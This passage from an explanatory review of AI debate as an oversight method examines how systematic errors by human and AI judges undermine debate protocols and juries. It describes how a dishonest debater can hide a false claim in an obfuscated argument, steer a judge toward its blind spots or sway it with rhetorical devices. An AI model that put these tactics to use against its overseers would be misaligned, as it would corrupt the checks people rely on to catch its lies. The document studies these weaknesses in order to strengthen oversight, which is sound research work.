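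The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads every bit correctly. The researchers leave questions of human judgement for later work. Because the judge reads so little, the whole verdict depends on one gate. If a person did the checking and always misread the same 2% of gates, a dishonest challenger facing a million correct gates could pick any of the roughly 20,000 that the person would misread.

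### Arguments that can survive some errors

Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is false but can't find the flaw. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime even when nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factors. At least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the opponent can't tell which to challenge. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

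Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate to deal with obfuscation. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick out a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice gains almost nothing from the obfuscation. Human judgement is used only in the last round.

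In return, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning that if each sub-answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*, however the errors combine. Suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies), so *ρ* is 4.

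The researchers prove that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer its sub-questions, she gives the right answer to nearly all questions when both sides play well. They corrected the definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The result holds on average over many questions, assumes that training finds those good strategies, and again treats the human's answer in the last round as the truth. They name systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

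Stability offers some protection against a biased judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the drug studies, the majority still stands. But the protection weakens with each level of argument. Suppose the soundness of each study rests on a two-thirds majority of smaller points, and each of those points on another two-thirds majority. To overturn the conclusion, the judge has to be wrong about a quarter of the supporting points at each of the three levels, or (1/4)³ = 1/64 (1.6%) of the supporting points at the bottom. A judge who is wrong about 2% of those bottom-level points could get the conclusion wrong if the errors fell in the worst places. If there are dozens of points at each level, random errors would almost never fall in those places.

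Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proved a stronger guarantee for the same kind of argument. Bob checks that Alice's argument is stable and then picks a sub-claim at random, with weights calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice's original answer is false, a debate with *d* levels catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is at least one debate in 64, so about 191 debates are enough to catch her 95% of the time. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

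Random selection limits steering, although Alice still writes the sub-claims. But the protocol counts any mismatch with the judge's answer as a lie. If Alice tells the truth and the judge is wrong on 2% of the final questions, she has about a 98% chance of being counted as a liar at least once in 191 debates. If the errors are random, asking five people each time and taking the majority answer reduces that chance to about 1.5%. If the five share a systematic error, Alice can win only by predicting their mistake. Li and colleagues define the right answer as whatever the judge says, so this doesn't contradict their theorem.

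They also prove that a protocol can't succeed with substantially fewer than *ρ*^*d* judgements if it can only ask the judge questions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater but assumes more about the task. In one version of the method, the result must stay the same even if any small share of the human answers is wrong, so the task also tolerates systematic errors that affect less than that share of the questions asked. The paper suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Rephrasing may remove an error that depends on wording, but asking more people won't correct an error that most of them share, which is also a problem for proposals to use juries.

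### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to make debate itself tolerate human error. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a share *ε* of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, the debater who argues against Alice, may choose a rule that marks up to a share *ε* of all questions as unreliable, and he can replace the human answers to those questions with anything he likes.

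If Bob knows where people go wrong, he can correct every error. He can also abuse this power, so Alice needs an argument that still holds if he overwrites any such share of the answers. A ten-step argument that needs every step would fail, because Bob could overwrite one. Irving states that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives this overwriting. He gives no formal proof and is unsure what happens with realistic debaters.

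The limit also depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 98% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters keep steering them to the other 2%. Irving himself points out this risk. Developers could instead count the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that people are right about nearly all of those.

Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Cliff considers each question with no memory of the others, and developers test him on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff might have to work out most of his objections before the debate begins, which could be very hard.

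In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare people's judgements with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help estimate *ε*. Failing that, he suggested that developers could raise *ε* until it starts to block useful work and then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

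Neither answer fully meets the objection. Comparing quick judgements with careful ones reveals only the errors that people avoid by taking care, so it would miss a bias that the experts share. Raising *ε* as far as possible while still getting useful work shows how much error developers can tolerate, but people may make more errors than that.

Dai also doubted that Alice could win at all. He imagined an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob could overwrite every one of them without exceeding his limit. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was. It depends on Bob choosing his rule after seeing the question, as he does in Irving's version with Cliff, and Irving's reply doesn't address this point. If Bob's limit counted only the questions in the current debate, he couldn't overwrite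 them all. But the assumption would then have to hold in every debate, including those where Alice steers towards the judge's errors.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single share can't capture the structure of human error. Tiredness may cause fairly random mistakes, while manipulation causes mistakes in a predictable direction. The rhetorical devices in the Brown University experiment, for example, shifted people's votes without depending on one rare kind of question, so a debater could use such devices to create errors instead of having to find existing ones.

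### The step that fails in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues make a safety case for an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an isolated data centre. They argue that training brings the debaters close to their best strategies, that the agent then gives few wrong answers, that continued training keeps errors rare during use, and that the remaining errors are tolerable in this setting.

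The argument that good debating leads to few wrong answers fails if human judges make systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of each branch. They need to show that an actual debate gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one, and that the exhaustive one is mostly right. Prover-estimator debate is meant to meet the first requirement. But if the judges are systematically wrong, an actual debate that matches the exhaustive one will reproduce their errors.

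The later steps can't repair this. Continued training would keep rewarding the same errors, and the calculation of how many errors the setting can tolerate would start from the wrong figure. An agent that takes 10,000 actions makes about ten bad ones at an error rate of 0.1%, but 200 at 2%. Buhl and colleagues assume that each bad action could do as much damage as possible.

Judges who see only the end of a branch can also miss a false argument without misjudging any single claim. A debater might use a word in different senses in two sub-claims, so that each looks true on its own. Cross-examination can expose this by questioning separate copies of the debater and comparing their answers, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

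Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They exclude questions about values, where they expect more moral and emotional bias, but think reasoning errors will remain. They also plan to use a model that imitates human judges, so they need evidence that the imitation adds little systematic error. An AI judge's preference for longer arguments would be evidence against this.

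They suggest measuring human error with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but people may make different mistakes in other subjects. Where no answers are known, researchers can look only for biases they already know about. Nobody has established how much systematic error would be acceptable. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments on code and puzzles test a narrower requirement, that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal when answers can be verified. Even if debate meets that requirement, the safety case would still need a limit on human error for questions whose answers can't be verified.

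## Do panels of judges cancel bias or multiply it?

A panel of judges can outvote one member's mistake, but not a mistake that most of its members make. If an odd number *N* of judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, then

probability that the majority is right = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *N*. Seven judges who are each right 60% of the time are right together 71% of the time. If a shared bias makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the panel is right 29% of the time. Voting pushes the result further from 50% in whichever direction the judges already lean.

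Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a bias affects a third of the questions, and each judge is right on 20% of those and 80% of the rest.

| Questions | One judge | Seven judges voting |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the bias (two-thirds) | 80% | 97% |
| Affected by the bias (one-third) | 20% | 3% |
| All | 60% | 66% |

The panel is more accurate than a single judge and also more biased. A panel amplifies bias when its judges share a leaning but otherwise make mistakes independently. Seven copies of a model that always give the same verdict would inherit the model's bias without amplifying it.

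### Correlated errors

In the example, one judge's mistake makes another's more likely, because both struggle with the same questions. *SLMJury* gives a formula for what this costs. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then

variance of the share of wrong votes = *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]/*K*

Here *ρ* is one-third, so seven judges reduce random variation in the vote only as much as 7/(1 + 6/3) ≈ 2.3 independent judges would. Even a very large panel would do no better than three independent judges. The formula covers only this random variation. If the judges are wrong more often than right, reducing it makes a wrong verdict more likely.

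The same study shows how strong the correlation can be. Small language models, given a reference solution, marked answers as right or wrong. The researchers took the five best models and tried all ten panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single model. If its three members had erred independently, it would have been right about 97% of the time. The members came from two model families, Phi and Qwen, so mixing developers didn't make their errors independent. Not all of this correlation is bias, since some answers are hard for any judge to mark, and the program that supplied the official marks may have got a few wrong.

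### Debate by jury

In his Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed putting debates before juries of people. He is concerned that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. A jury helps if its members have different blind spots.

The earlier example, in which a debater can reach 125 final questions, shows how much a panel might help. If a single judge always gets the same 2% of questions wrong, the debater has up to a 92% chance of reaching one of them. With three jurors, each wrong about a different, unrelated 2%, the debater needs a question that at least two of them misjudge. Only about 0.12% of questions meet that condition, and the chance of reaching one falls to 14%. With seven jurors it is below 0.1%. If the jurors all misjudge the same 2%, adding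 more of them does not reduce the debater's chance.

Voudouris himself warned that when jurors share biases, combining their verdicts can amplify the error. Based on the Brown University experiment on rhetorical devices, using one in an evenly balanced debate would raise a debater's chance of winning over one person from 50% to 58.6%. If seven people reacted that way independently and then voted, the debater would win 68% of the time, roughly double the advantage with one person.

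Voudouris also wrote *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. Carro and colleagues cite it as a theoretical argument that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking, and set out to test the idea.

### People voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy improved most after a debate when their votes were pooled. They grouped people who had judged debates individually and took each group's majority answer before and after the debate. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by each person's confidence. Both gains are statistically significant (p = .028).

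Much of the majority vote's improvement comes from its lower starting point. The votes seem to come from the 219 people who read a debate either alone or before a discussion with others. Their individual accuracy rose from 47.5% before the debate to 60.7% after it. Because fewer than half were right beforehand, voting lowered the starting figure. After the debate, the majority vote was only about two points more accurate than the average individual.

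The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is also weak. The percentages imply 72 groups, and only two more were correct with weighting than without it, both before and after the debate. Confident judgements were right more often, though. After a debate, 74% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with about 61% of all judgements.

Voting could also strengthen the influence of prior beliefs. In the main experiment, 70% of grounded judges and 44% of erroneous judges were right after the debate. If seven judges of the same kind decided by majority vote, their errors were independent, and all questions were equally hard, grounded juries would be right 88% of the time and erroneous juries 38%. Average accuracy would rise from 57% to 63%, but the gap between the two kinds would grow from 26 points to 50.

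Discussion did little to help people reach the right answer. In one experiment, 127 people met in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. Of these, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 were right after it. In another, 105 people each joined a discussion with two models, and the number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be chance. The researchers had assigned the two models opposite answers, so this was closer to a second debate than to a jury discussion.

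### Panels with a mistaken majority

Carro and colleagues gave the AI panels a harder test. They assigned beliefs as they had for single judges and made the majority as narrow as possible, two to one or four to three. Two panels judged each debate, one with a grounded majority and one with an erroneous majority. If every judge followed its assigned belief, the panels would be right exactly half the time.

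Voting barely improved on that. With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, or from 52.5% to 55.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Neither gain is significant, and panels of seven weren't reliably more accurate after the debate than panels of three.

Weighted panels of seven started higher, at 63.1% before the debate. The researchers think a confident minority could outweigh the majority more often in a larger panel. The grounded judges were also more confident on average than the erroneous ones. Weighting by confidence would not help with people who are confident in a false belief.

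When the judges discussed the debate, their own beliefs mattered less but their accuracy did not improve. These are the figures for individual judges in the three-member panels:

| Stage | Grounded, right | Erroneous, right | Average | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 91.2% | 10.9% | 51% | 80 |
| After the debate | 97.1% | 3.9% | 50.5% | 93 |
| After the discussion | 84.7% | 15.3% | 50% | 69 |

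The gap shrank mostly because judges adopted the majority view, not because they corrected their bias. During the discussion, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. The panel's verdict therefore depended less on what each judge believed and more on which belief happened to have one more judge behind it.

Requiring the judges to agree made this worse. The share of minority judges who switched rose to 53.8%, and group accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it. Nearly all of the decline came from panels with a grounded majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The averages imply that accuracy on panels with an erroneous majority stayed at about 5% or 6%. The consensus requirement helped lone mistaken judges win over the other two more than it helped lone correct judges.

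The same asymmetry appeared without a consensus rule. In panels of three, 25.8% of grounded judges in the minority gave up the right answer, while 17.7% of erroneous judges in the minority adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The paper suggests that false positions may be more persuasive, but the evidence is weak because the difference wasn't significant in an analysis that took confidence into account (p = .22). Another possible explanation is that the erroneous judges followed their instructions more closely.

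### Does diversity help?

Discussion did help in panels of seven that mixed five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion (p = .006). In panels made up only of Claude, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The asymmetry between right and wrong minorities also reversed in the mixed panels of seven, where 27.8% of minority judges who were wrong adopted the right answer and only 11.1% of those who were right gave it up.

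This supports the case for diverse juries, but the mixed panels' judges also had a demographic persona in their instructions. They were more accurate before the debate, at about 61%, compared with an average of about 52% for the same five models judging alone with just the assigned belief. The personas may have weakened the false beliefs, making the judges easier to correct. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the personas from that of the different models.

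They also didn't test voting in the mixed panels. A vote among those seven judges, without any discussion, might have done as well.

### Critics and reviewers

The models on a panel can also have different roles, such as judging and criticising the judgement. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two such designs on pairs of chatbot answers. In the first, a judge gives a verdict, then keeps or revises it over three rounds in response to a critic that is encouraged to disagree. The paper calls this group discussion of a verdict a debate. In the second, several models judge independently, and a reviewer either selects one of their judgements or writes its own.

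To measure bias, the researchers changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the two answers, lengthened one answer, told the models that most people preferred one, or asked the models to reason independently first. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on 439 pairs. In the discussions, it acted as both judge and critic. As reviewer, it read the judgements of four models, including its own.

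| Share of verdicts unchanged | Order swapped | Answer lengthened | Majority claimed | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 79.3% | 78.9% | 74.0% | 86.9% |
| Discussion, round 1 | 66.3% | 70.4% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Discussion, round 2 | 68.1% | 70.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
| Discussion, round 3 | 69.2% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Reviewer selects a judgement | 83.1% | 73.8% | 71.5% | 86.3% |
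| Reviewer writes its own | 85.4% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 86.6% |

The pattern also appeared on average across all nine pairings of judge and critic. On a second set of 480 pairs, the share of verdicts unchanged by a swap fell from 79% to 70% after one round of discussion and stayed there. The size of the drop depended on the critic. With a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 as judge, the share fell from 77% to 59% when DeepSeek-V3 was the critic, but only to 75% when Llama 3.3 was.

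Ma and colleagues' measure can't establish their conclusion that discussion amplifies bias, because it counts changed verdicts without showing which way they went. A verdict that changes when the judge reasons first, for example, may have improved. A critic that argues against whatever the judge said will also make the verdict less stable, and the consistency scores fell for all four changes at once, which is what extra noise would produce. Running each discussion twice with the same prompt, as Lukassen and colleagues did for single judges, would show how much of the drop is bias.

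Review worked better, at least for position bias. Pools of two judgements generally gave less consistent verdicts than a single judge, but larger pools matched the single judge's consistency and made the verdict depend less on order, though not on length. The models may favour different positions but all favour longer answers, in which case pooling would cancel the first bias and keep the second. If every judgement contains the same mistake, a reviewer could correct it only by writing its own verdict instead of selecting one, and only if it doesn't share the mistake.

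The researchers also tried adding one unbiased member, an older Qwen model modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With this model as critic, GPT-4o-mini kept 81.5% of its verdicts after three rounds when the order changed, slightly more than it did alone and far more than the 69.2% it kept with itself as critic. Llama 3.3 kept 78.8%, compared with 82.3% alone and 69.0% with itself as critic. The unbiased critic therefore prevented most of the loss of consistency that discussion otherwise caused. This result doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge that copied the critic every time would be perfectly consistent but repeat all of the critic's other mistakes. In the review design, adding the same model made little difference, since the reviewer didn't favour its judgements.

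### A strict judge and a lenient one

One way to try to balance a panel is to give its members opposite roles. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models score Korean essays and English summaries from 1 to 5. In one condition, a strict judge and a lenient judge, both built on the same model, read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The final score was the average of the two.

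| Average score | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| One judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 3.96 |

Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one didn't balance their scores. The pair scored lower than one judge did and, according to the paper, well below the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges working separately. The lenient judge must have shifted its scores more than the strict one did. The typical distance from the human score (the root-mean-square error) rose from 0.64 with one judge to 0.94 with the pair on the essays, and from 0.68 to 0.81 on the summaries.

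Most of the harm came from the judges' roles. Two neutral judges who exchanged scores had errors of 0.73 on essays and 0.69 on summaries, so exchanging scores explains roughly a third of the increase on essays and almost none on summaries. Seeing each other's scores wasn't the problem either, since the errors grew to 1.04 on essays and 0.99 on summaries when Song and colleagues hid the scores and let the judges share only their reasons.

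In a debate, this shift matters most when a judge must accept or reject a single solution, because strictness then favours the critic. Models also differ in how much a role affects them. In *SLMJury*, an instruction to be lenient cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it began to accept wrong answers, while Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

### Why similar judges converge

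*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models group discussion mathematically. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading the others' answers, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

Suppose the agents share a misconception, with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 6 on the wrong one. Each is then right 40% of the time. An agent that reads five answers will see, on average, two right and three wrong. Adding these to its weights gives 6 and 9, so its chance of answering correctly is still 40%. In general, the expected belief never changes, which makes it a martingale, but the beliefs of individual groups do change. If four of the five answers are wrong, the chance drops to a third, which makes more wrong answers likely in the next round. Each group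 therefore drifts towards an agreement that depends partly on chance in the early rounds.

In this model, discussion leaves a shared bias the same size, whereas a vote among seven independent judges would lower a 40% chance of being right to 29%. Most groups vote after discussion has made their answers more alike, so their vote should amplify the bias less than a vote among independent judges would. Choi and colleagues also prove that the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right, assuming that the right answer starts out as the most likely one. If a misconception is the most likely answer, the same proof implies that the majority will almost certainly choose it.

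In their experiments with five copies of a small model, voting was more accurate on average than discussion. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.1% of the time alone, 73.8% with the best form of discussion and 76.9% with a simple vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Discussion did slightly better on the one benchmark that resembles judging, where the model has to say which reply people preferred, but the accuracies were close to chance.

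The theory is incomplete. On arithmetic, Qwen was right 81% of the time alone and 99% by vote, but only 67% after five rounds in which every agent saw every answer. If beliefs held steady on average, accuracy shouldn't have fallen that far. In the theory, all answers are equally persuasive, but real agents also respond to arguments and confidence. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Estornell and Liu for the view that agents with similar designs or training data reinforce one another, and that a majority can prevail even when it is systematically wrong.

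Agreement among judges after a discussion is weak evidence that they are right. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of discussion removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A check on the vote corrected errors when applied before the discussion but had no effect when applied afterwards. Recording each judge's verdict before the discussion takes almost no extra effort, and developers can use split votes to decide which debates a person should review.

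### Giving jurors opposite biases

A panel's vote can't correct a bias that all its judges share, but whoever runs the panel can easily counter position bias by varying the order in which judges read the two sides. Suppose seven judges vote independently, and each picks the side they read first in 60% of evenly matched debates. If they all read the debate in the same order, the first side wins the panel's vote 71% of the time. If four judges read it in one order and three in the other, the side that four judges read first wins only 53% of the time. This works when the debaters write simultaneously.

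Reducing the bias from prior beliefs requires choosing jurors whose beliefs differ. After a debate, human judges with grounded beliefs were right 70% of the time, and those with erroneous beliefs 44%. At those rates, a majority vote of seven jurors would be right 88% of the time if all had grounded beliefs and 38% if all had erroneous ones. A jury of four grounded and three erroneous members would be right 70% of the time, and one of three grounded and four erroneous members 62%. Mixing the jury therefore cuts the difference from 50 points to eight, again assuming that jurors err independently and vote without discussion.

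Developers would need to know only which belief people disagree about, not whether it is true. They would have to ask potential jurors about it beforehand, which they could do only for disagreements they had thought of. If nearly everyone holds the same misconception, developers have no second group to recruit from.
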